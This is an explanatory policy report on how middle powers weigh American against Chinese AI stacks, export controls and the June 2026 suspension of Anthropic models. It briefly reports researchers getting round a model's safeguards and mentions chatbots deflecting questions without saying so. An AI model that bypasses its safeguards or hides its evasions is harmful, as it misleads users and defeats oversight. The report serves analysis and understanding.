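# How middle powers choose between American and Chinese AI, and whether the models' political values come with them

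## What is an AI stack, and what does a country choose when it chooses one?

An AI stack is the set of layers that an AI service needs to run: chips, the data centres and cloud services that house them, models, and the applications people use. American and Chinese companies dominate several of these layers, so almost every other government that wants modern AI buys or borrows part of the stack from one or both countries. This dependence raises the worry that a foreign company or government could cut the service off, and that a model built abroad may carry foreign political positions and moral judgements.

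Analysts divide the AI stack in different ways. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, uses a common five-layer list with energy at the bottom. The US government's list, which Eric Omorogieva sets out in the New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy*, omits energy and adds data pipelines and security measures. Four layers are enough to follow a single service from top to bottom.

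### One chatbot, four layers

Suppose a ministry in a medium-sized country wants a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about pensions and permits.

The citizen sees only the application, a chat window connected to the ministry's documents. A local software firm or the ministry's staff can build it. The ministry decides whether it stays online. It also controls much of how the chatbot behaves, because it can tell the underlying model to answer in the national language, discuss only benefits and pass difficult cases to a person.

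The model generates the answers, and there are fewer suppliers to choose from at this layer. If the ministry uses the model over the internet, the developer can withdraw it or replace it with a version that answers differently, even if the ministry has changed nothing. The developer can't do either if the ministry runs its own copy.

The model runs on computers in a data centre, which most governments rent. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, expects the American cloud market to bring in $467 billion a year by 2028, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services taking close to two-thirds of it (*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, 2026). A cloud company can suspend the ministry's account by its own choice or because a court or government orders it to. These companies now sell "sovereign" versions of their clouds to worried governments. Microsoft's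 version lets the customer keep the encryption keys outside the company's cloud so that Microsoft can't read the data, but this does much less to protect against suspension. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, read the promise as an implicit admission that American jurisdiction still applies. That seems right, since the companies would have no reason to make the promise if such an order were impossible.

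Renting from both American and Chinese providers changes a country's exposure but does not remove it. Malaysia hosts Amazon and Alibaba data centres, so it can leave either provider, but Huynh (2026) points out in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that this puts infrastructure on Malaysian soil within reach of both American and Chinese law.

Chips are the bottom layer of the stack. The American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures an estimated 92% of the most advanced chips, according to Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and because those machines contain American parts, the US government can influence where ASML sells them. Chips a country has already installed will generally keep working during a diplomatic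 dispute, but its future orders are vulnerable. For example, American export controls on Nvidia chips caused long procurement delays for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

So somebody can withhold something at every layer, but some layers influence what the chatbot tells a pensioner more than others. A chipmaker has practically no influence, and a cloud company has little unless it also supplies the model or adds its own filters. The chatbot's tone and the views it expresses come from the top two layers.

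### Closed and open-weight models

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training produces these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to text.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the file on servers that it controls or authorises. The ministry sends each question to those servers through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and gets an answer back. It never holds the model, so its access can end without its consent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts how every user of two Anthropic models lost access in this way in June 2026. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file. The ministry can download it, run it on any sufficiently powerful machine and train it further, subject to the licence. The developer has no practical way to take the copy back. Well-known examples include the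 Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and the Llama models from the American company Meta.

API-only models and open-weight models are both common. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes 102 notable models from 2025. Developers offered 47 of them only through an API, and unrestricted open weights were the second most common type of release.

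Developers often release a model's weights without the code used to train it. They withheld the training code for 81 of those 102 models and released it as open source for only four. A ministry that downloads a model can therefore alter it while knowing little about how it was trained. The ministry also has to find the machines and engineers to run the model, and wait for the developer to publish the next version. Chatham House still judges relying on foreign open models to be significantly better for a middle power than relying on foreign proprietary ones, though it acknowledges that this is still reliance.

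A downloadable file also makes it easy to mix suppliers. One example is K2 Think, a model from a state-founded university in Abu Dhabi. Its developers started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and credited another Chinese company, DeepSeek, for their training method. They trained and tested the model on hardware from the American chipmaker Cerebras, and it runs in data centres that the Emirati firm G42 operates. Qwen is the base model, and K2 Think is a derivative model, which a developer makes by further training somebody else's model. India, by contrast, runs its own language models on largely American clouds and chips. CSET calls such arrangements "partial sovereignty" and argues that this is how countries actually build. A government that "chooses a stack" usually makes several purchases from different sellers over several years.

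### Where the chatbot's behaviour comes from

Four things shape what the ministry's chatbot will say, and they come into play in order.

The first is the initial training, or pre-training, in which developers have the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model picks up grammar and facts this way, and also the assumptions of the writers. If one side of a border dispute has written far more about it than the other, the model can reflect that imbalance.

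Next, in post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward it for answers they prefer, until it behaves like an assistant instead of merely continuing text. They also teach it what to decline, and a company can train it to avoid subjects its government dislikes. Both kinds of training change the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets the effects of that training.

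The other two stages don't change the model's weights. A service usually places hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. On a pension service, for example, these might tell the model to be polite and avoid politics. The operator may also run filters, which are separate programs that check questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and block or replace what they catch.

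A ministry that runs a downloaded model writes its own hidden instructions and chooses its own filters, while a citizen who uses the developer's app gets the developer's instructions and filters. The same model can therefore answer a question on the ministry's server but not in the app, so a test result means little unless the tester states which one they tested.

A chatbot can avoid a question by refusing to answer or by deflecting. Suppose a citizen asks the ministry's chatbot whether the police acted lawfully when they cleared a protest last spring. The chatbot refuses if it states that it cannot discuss the event. It deflects if it instead explains how to apply for a permit to demonstrate, without acknowledging that it has avoided the question. Researchers can count refusals fairly easily, but identifying deflections takes a reader's judgement, and the citizen may not notice one.

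A single instance of either does not prove bad intent, since a pensions chatbot, for example, should perhaps avoid questions about policing. The term "political restriction" applies only when a model consistently refuses or deflects questions, or slants its answers, on particular political subjects. Even then, we cannot tell from the answer alone which of the four stages produced it.

### Middle powers and sovereign AI

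A middle power here is a country other than the United States and China with enough money, skill, resources or market size to bargain over AI. The European Union counts as a middle power when its members act together. Authors define the group quite differently, though, and a strategy that suits the countries in one definition may be useless to those in another.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, defines middle powers as nations with significant institutional and industrial capacity that cannot develop frontier AI, the most advanced kind. Brookings mainly means Europe, Japan and South Korea. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) argues against defining the group by wealth, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules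 for AI providers in its sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over frontier developers through its market, regional influence or regulation. France and Canada only just qualify. Their companies Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, but the estimated computing power used is below the frontier threshold, which Schwab and colleagues take from a Californian law. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Building Digital Infrastructure for the AI Era* uses the term most broadly, and its interviews with officials of "Middle Power states" included officials from Cambodia and Senegal.

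"Sovereign AI" is an even looser term. Späth defines AI sovereignty as autonomous control over every layer, and concludes that virtually no state can have it. Chatham House's definition requires only that a country be able to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, which a competent government might manage with mostly foreign parts. The usable meaning is close to Chatham House's. It is a government's effort to control some layers of the AI its country uses, and seldom to own them all. Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for the superpowers, so they also fall short of Späth's definition.

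The term "sovereign AI" calls for some caution because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, popularised it. In 2023 he was telling audiences that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI, and Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that such projects now bring Nvidia roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. They also find that products sold under the label often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the seller.

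### The size of the gap

Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 show why nobody outside the two leaders plans to match them layer for layer.

| | Private AI investment, 2025 ($ billion) | Notable AI models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.88 | 59 |
| China | 12.41 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 5.90 | 1 |
| France | 4.36 | 1 |
| Canada | 4.28 | 1 |
| Singapore | 1.82 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1.78 | 8 |

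The thirteen largest recipients of private AI investment after the United States and China drew about $37.5 billion between them, about 13% of the American total. The Chinese figure is too low because it leaves out most state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that state-run investment funds, called government guidance funds, put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Computing power is as unevenly distributed as private investment. According to Späth, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, China has 15% and the European Union has around 5%.

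The model counts come from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff pick "notable" models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or heavy citation. A model counts for every country where at least one of its authors is affiliated with an institution. The first edition of Stanford HAI's report gave 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea, and those numbers still circulate. South Korea's science ministry then asked for a review of the Korean models, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. The revision also raised the American and Chinese counts and left the order unchanged. South Korea has the least private investment in the table but the most models after the United States and China. Five of its eight models came out of a government programme, so private investment is a poor guide to what a determined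 state can produce. Brookings says, however, that the Korean models do not rival the best American and Chinese systems.

Much of the public money has gone into supercomputers. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, while South Asia has 2. A supercomputer at home helps a country control access, but it does not affect whose values the model expresses. *Sovereign AI* (2025) covers this concern by listing norms as a pillar of sovereignty alongside data, compute and models.

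Who can cut off a ministry's AI model is a separate question from who shaped its answers. If the ministry downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own chips, neither Beijing nor Washington can readily switch it off, but a company under Chinese law decided what the model learned to avoid. If the ministry rents a closed American model, it may have no objection to the answers but could lose the service within hours.

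## What do the United States and China offer, and on what terms?

Both governments want middle powers to use their country's AI. The American government promotes ready-made AI packages from American companies, and it wants partner countries to stay out of rival coalitions. China's main attraction is a set of models that anyone can download. The Chinese government has also founded an international AI organisation, which it presents as open and inclusive.

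### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the AI export programme on 23 July 2025 by signing Executive Order 14320. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), aims to spread "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" worldwide and to reduce dependence on technology from America's adversaries, which in practice means China. The Commerce Department had until 21 October to invite proposals, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that sent the department recommendations for the programme. The department opened the call on 1 April 2026, more than five months late.

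Companies apply in groups called consortia. Each consortium must cover five layers: hardware (including cloud services), tools for preparing data, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or public administration. The first round was for "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that can apply without a particular buyer in mind. American officials then present the approved packages to foreign governments and companies, which don't have to buy all five layers. The ministry with the pensions chatbot could order everything from one consortium, or only the cloud and the model.

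The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the program's nationality rules. An American company must lead each consortium. American content should make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, although the Commerce Department can accept less. American owners must hold at least 51% of any company that owns the model. An open-weight model from elsewhere can qualify if an American company adapts, secures and supports it, but one from a "country of concern" cannot. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi among the Chinese models this rule excludes.

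The department can make an exception to let a foreign "national champion" supply the model or lead the hardware layer, but only in a package for its own country. GPPi's example is Mistral supplying the model in a package for France. This is probably the programme's most useful clause for a government worried about foreign values, because the government could keep a domestic model while using the American layers underneath. It would first have to persuade the Commerce Secretary that the arrangement serves the American national interest.

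After approval, which the department calls designation, officials introduce the companies to foreign governments, prioritise their export-licence applications and refer them to federal lenders. Trump's order lets those lenders offer loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risks such as expropriation. The Export-Import Bank, one of the likely lenders, started an initiative called ExportAI on 21 May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Designation does not guarantee a licence or a loan, and foreign buyers can still choose other offers.

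The first round drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials presented this as better than expected, but former Commerce officials said in a Politico report cited by GPPi that they had expected far more.

On 16 November 2026 the department designated the first 33 consortia under the scheme, which it was by then calling the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI. Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the business-software company's package, which runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture and includes AI agents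 that use either its xGen models or other companies' models. The department set 30 November as the opening date for a second route, under which consortia form around a particular deal and supply only the layers that deal needs.

It is unclear how much difference any of this will make. By IFP's count, American companies already accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States in 2025, before the menu existed. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. IFP is more hopeful about contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, where it thinks a modest loan guarantee or insurance policy can sway the choice between American and Chinese technology. The first packages are only weeks old, so they have no sales record yet that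 could settle the disagreement.

Officials also talk about the programme as a way to spread values. In *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt hoped that the next generation of AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values", but he didn't say which values. The department's selection criteria cover compliance with the programme's rules, the goals of Trump's order, national security and cybersecurity, but not a model's answers on politics or morality.

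"Standards" and "governance models" are easier to define. The standards include American cybersecurity frameworks. On governance, Trump told the State Department to support "pro-innovation" regulation in partner countries and to look for foreign rules that hold American products back, so the government is deliberately promoting light regulation abroad. The programme's criteria don't select for a moral outlook, so if the models also carry one, it will come from how the companies trained them.

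### Pax Silica

The State Department runs the diplomatic side of the American offer, a coalition called Pax Silica. Its members aim to depend less on China by cooperating on AI supply chains, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration on 12 December 2025, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The European Union joined in late June 2026 after France initially opposed the move. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, counted 25 signatories by August, while Brookings counts 24.

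A wider group of 35 countries has signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. Its signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Members hope for technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a secure place in the supply chain. Some have done well. In November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

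Membership evidently does not exempt a country from American export controls. Singapore was a founding signatory, yet in the same month it appeared on a list of five countries that now need an American licence for advanced chips, because officials see a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. The other four are Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

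It may, however, come with a demand for loyalty. On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Brookings, the department describes signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that is incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The penalty is exclusion from the coalition, according to the Reuters story, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it, and the department declined to comment.

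The obvious target is China's new AI organisation, though the draft never names China. Brookings worries that the wording could also cover a joint project between, say, Europe, Japan and South Korea that doesn't involve China. The phrase about conflicting expectations should narrow the wording's scope, since a shared European and Japanese computing centre could duplicate American efforts without conflicting with them. But the State Department would decide what counts as a conflict, so the worry is reasonable.

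By October the department was saying something similar in public. It said it could not trust a member government that was "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision" for AI, according to *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The word "substantively" could allow the department to tolerate a government that joins the Chinese organisation but does little there. This may be useful to the department because Kazakhstan has already joined both groups.

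Both wordings concern the initiatives that governments join and don't mention what ministries buy or download, so a Pax Silica member could run its pensions chatbot on Qwen without obviously breaching either. GPPi still expects the Trump administration to try to "convince or coerce" countries not to build on Chinese AI. An earlier American campaign tried to do the same with Chinese 5G equipment, with mixed results.

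### China's offer

China offers open-weight models that cost very little to obtain. According to Brookings, this weakens the commercial case for middle powers to spend heavily on their own general-purpose models.

China is weaker in the lower layers of the stack. IFP judges that China lags far behind the United States in supplying chips at scale, though it may win over smaller countries by bundling modest numbers of chips with other technology infrastructure. Chinese companies also sell cloud services abroad, as Alibaba does from its data centres in Malaysia. But a country can use Chinese models without Chinese chips or cloud services, as the Emirati developers of K2 Think did.

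In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan, at least, hopes membership will give it a say in regional and global AI standards. The State Department's word "duplicative" is therefore a little odd, since Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains. The Chinese organization overlaps more clearly with the AI Opportunity Statement, because both deal with how governments should approach AI.

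Beijing argues for openness on the grounds that AI is too important for a couple of countries to own. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the Associated Press that the two powers should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", and that "AI should not be owned by major countries". This argument would appeal to a government that cannot afford to build a frontier model and cannot risk a dispute with Washington.

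It also suits China's position. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a powerful network of allies. Wang (2026), in *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI*, reports that a Chinese academic advised Beijing to make its products "indispensable" to middle powers. The academic does not speak for the government, but openness and dependence can go together, since a ministry that builds its services around Qwen still relies on Alibaba for the next version.

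### The dispute over copying

American officials and AI companies say that some of what China gives away came from the United States. They accuse Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, a method of training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a closed model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This requires enough access to keep asking questions, but not the closed model's weights. Developers also routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, so the dispute is about permission and scale.

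Beijing rejects the accusation. It says the United States wants a monopoly on AI and is restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The complaint about chips may be justified, but it doesn't show whether the copying happened. Outsiders will struggle to find out, because the best evidence is in the American companies' records of who asked their models what.

If Chinese developers rely heavily on the outputs of American models, American companies could slow the next Chinese releases by detecting and blocking the queries used to collect those outputs. This would not affect models that a middle power's ministries already run on their own machines. Distillation could also make it harder to classify models as American or Chinese, since a Chinese model trained on an American model's answers might pick up some of its habits along with its skills.

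### The open-weight capability gap

The best Chinese open-weight models come close to the best closed ones. Brookings calls them near-frontier, and GPPi notes that several recent releases compete near the frontier. The remaining gap in ability probably doesn't matter for a pensions chatbot, though it might for a national cyber-defence agency.

GPPi still sees a gap between the American laboratories and the rest of the field, and it expects any American administration to use access to the most advanced technology as both a reward and a threat while that gap lasts.

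The strength of the Chinese models is awkward for Washington because a government that wants a near-frontier model nobody can take back can get one from China. The exports programme can offer American open-weight models, but its rules exclude Kimi.

### Comparing the terms

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Usage fees for closed models and cloud | Weights free or nearly free; the buyer pays to run them |
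| Capability | Best closed models and most advanced chips | Near-frontier open-weight models; fewer chips to export |
| Control | Supplier can end access to closed models and cloud | Buyer keeps downloaded weights; supplier can still end cloud access |
| Exclusivity | No Chinese models in official packages; Pax Silica partners told to avoid competing initiatives | Beijing presents its organisation as inclusive; one founder is also in Pax Silica |
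| Finance | Federal loans, guarantees and insurance, case by case | State-backed companies; chips bundled with other infrastructure |

A buyer can combine the two offers, for example by running Kimi on Nvidia chips. Washington could make that harder. GPPi suggests that American negotiators might offer restricted chips or models only to countries that buy American technology across the whole stack, or make concessions on other issues in exchange for a promise to avoid Chinese AI. GPPi is speculating about how officials might use the programme, and designation itself imposes no such condition on buyers.

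American and foreign interests diverge most plainly over control. IFP urged the Commerce Department to favour cloud services operated by American companies, especially for countries that are not close allies, because the companies can check who their customers are and revoke their access. IFP regards this as a security advantage, but a customer worried about being cut off will see it as the main drawback. The November chip rule also favours American companies. In the five countries on its list, a local company needs a licence to obtain its own advanced chips, but an American company building there does not, provided it meets certain reporting requirements. For a Malaysian or Brazilian business, renting from an American cloud company has therefore become easier than owning the chips.

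The US government has less money to lend than its list of lending tools suggests. IFP calculates that the two likely lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation, have about $305 billion in total to spend over six years. That has to cover roads, power stations and everything else they support, and the Export-Import Bank's leaders have signalled that all of its remaining $100 billion could go to energy and minerals. By comparison, the largest American cloud companies were expecting to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Most of the money behind the American offer is therefore private, and it will tend to go where companies expect a profit. IFP describes their Chinese competitors as well resourced and state-backed, which could make them more willing to build in places that look unprofitable. Even a ministry that downloads a free model such as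 Kimi may well need a loan for the machines to run it.

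## Can access to a foreign AI stack be withdrawn?

Access can be withdrawn, and users can lose a closed model in an evening. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, and the company ended up switching them off for everyone. Neither the US nor the Chinese government could easily disable chips already in a ministry's server room or a model the ministry has already downloaded.

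### The June 2026 cut-off

At the start of that month, Anthropic was widening foreign access. About 50 organisations had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, through Project Glasswing, which lets defenders repair flaws before attackers exploit them. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. The countries included France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

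A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the general public.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not reliably check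 users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its other models running.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the workaround enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the letter did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order did very little to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them.

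*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained restricted (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The same day OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026), all with government approval. OpenAI did this at the government's request, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to such a process becoming the long-term default. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June,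 and access returned the next day. OpenAI set GPT-5.6's public launch for 9 July.

French politicians from nearly every party saw a "kill switch" in the June order. Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users, including Americans. When that failed, they used export controls, the strongest tool immediately available, which restrict foreigners by design. This explains the first letter convincingly but fits the second less well, because the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners. Whatever the motive, foreign defenders waited longer even once officials had time to decide who should have access.

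### Was the order legal?

Export controls are usually published as rules, but the US Commerce Department can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers cited in the June letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. This second power is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians.

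The bigger novelty was treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to say what the company has "released". The government could reply that a determined user can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but the department's own rules say that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Rozenshtein, however, finds the legal framework at least "facially plausible".

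This offers little reassurance to foreign customers, because a supplier facing criminal penalties will comply first and leave the legal argument to the courts. Anthropic complied within hours. An American customer with employees in Canada sued eleven days later, and the department lifted the controls a week after that.

### Closed models and cloud services

If the pensions chatbot had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped that Friday night. After some testing, the ministry could have moved it to one of Anthropic's older models or to another company's model. The older model would probably have answered questions about permits just as well. A team looking for flaws in a national power grid would have had a harder time finding a substitute.

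Customers who regain access may not get the same product back. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the US government on a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding work, and sends blocked requests to an older model. Foreign customers had no say in the change, and they can't read the rules that will apply next time. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

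Losing a cloud account would do wider damage than losing one model, because the ministry's databases and applications would go down too, as would any open-weight model running on the rented machines. A company can suspend an account quickly, while moving to another provider can take months. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so a government-ordered cut-off has a precedent. To use the same power against an ally, the president would have to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, a drastic and very public step. Brookings also considers a milder threat, that Washington could tighten the conditions on what cloud customers may do.

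Even if service is never interrupted, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store, in the country or abroad. A data centre in Toronto or Frankfurt therefore gives no protection if an American company runs it. Chatham House reports that a Canadian government white paper warned in November 2025 that foreign claims of this kind put the country's data sovereignty at risk. Microsoft's sovereign cloud lets customers keep their own encryption keys, but this helps much less with a hosted chatbot than with stored files, because the model normally has to process each question in readable form. Those questions often contain personal details, for example when people ask about a disability pension.

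### Chips

Restrictions on chips work slowly because they mostly affect future orders, though installed machines will eventually need spare parts and software updates. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry with money from 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors. An American licence requirement could hold up the whole project if it were imposed before delivery, but would mainly hold up its expansion if it came a year after.

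The United States has tightened and loosened its export rules in quick succession. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip exports country by country, and in May the Trump administration rescinded it. That year the Trump administration also began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision. A government planning a data centre over five years has to worry about future reversals as well as the current rules.

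American controls can also apply to goods that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, the Commerce Department claims authority over certain items made abroad if their makers used specified American technology or software. Brookings notes that these rules cover some foreign chipmaking equipment. They can also cover finished chips, so a purchase from a manufacturer outside the United States may still require an American licence.

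### Chinese services and Chinese weights

A ministry that uses a Chinese company's hosted service takes much the same risk as one that rents a closed American model. The company can end the service, and the Chinese government can give the company orders. According to Chatham House, Chinese rules also require companies that store data within China's jurisdiction to let the state access it. A ministry could avoid exposing its questions this way by running the same model on its own machines.

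The customer country can also end access itself. DeepSeek faces bans from German app stores over data protection. Removing the app would not affect copies of the weights that German companies have already downloaded.

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. American export law also exempts software that has already circulated widely, which would make it awkward to restrict an American open-weight model after release. But users may not get the next version, because an open-weight licence does not normally oblige the developer to publish one. Alibaba or Moonshot could stop publishing weights once enough foreign customers depended on them and would pay for a closed service. Beijing could also decide that its best models were too valuable, or too dangerous, to give away.

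There is little sign that China has restricted access to its AI. In September 2026, Brookings gave examples of superpowers restricting access, and all of them were American. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the best one that anyone could download. Beijing has good reasons to keep releasing such models while it courts third countries, but those reasons could weaken if it won those countries over.

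A halt would hurt users gradually, and some much more than others. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, so a bank that relied on a frozen model for cyber-defence could soon face attackers with better tools. The pensions chatbot could keep running on its existing model for years. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and the cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". The larger that gap is, the more a country loses when either government withdraws access.

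### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even the US Department of Defense, a far more powerful customer than any foreign ministry, has objected to depending on a supplier's closed model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

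The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court accepted this argument and upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

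The two objections have different consequences for a middle power. A buyer can read a supplier's limits on use before signing, and some governments may welcome a ban on mass surveillance. But the supplier can alter the model for as long as the contract lasts, and the appeals court's reasoning about that power would apply equally to a ministry in Ottawa or Seoul.

A dispute between Washington and an American AI company can also affect the company's foreign customers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes the suspicion that the order was further punishment. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later counts against that explanation. But if the dispute played any part, users in dozens of countries lost a service partly because of it.

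### Does mutual dependence protect middle powers?

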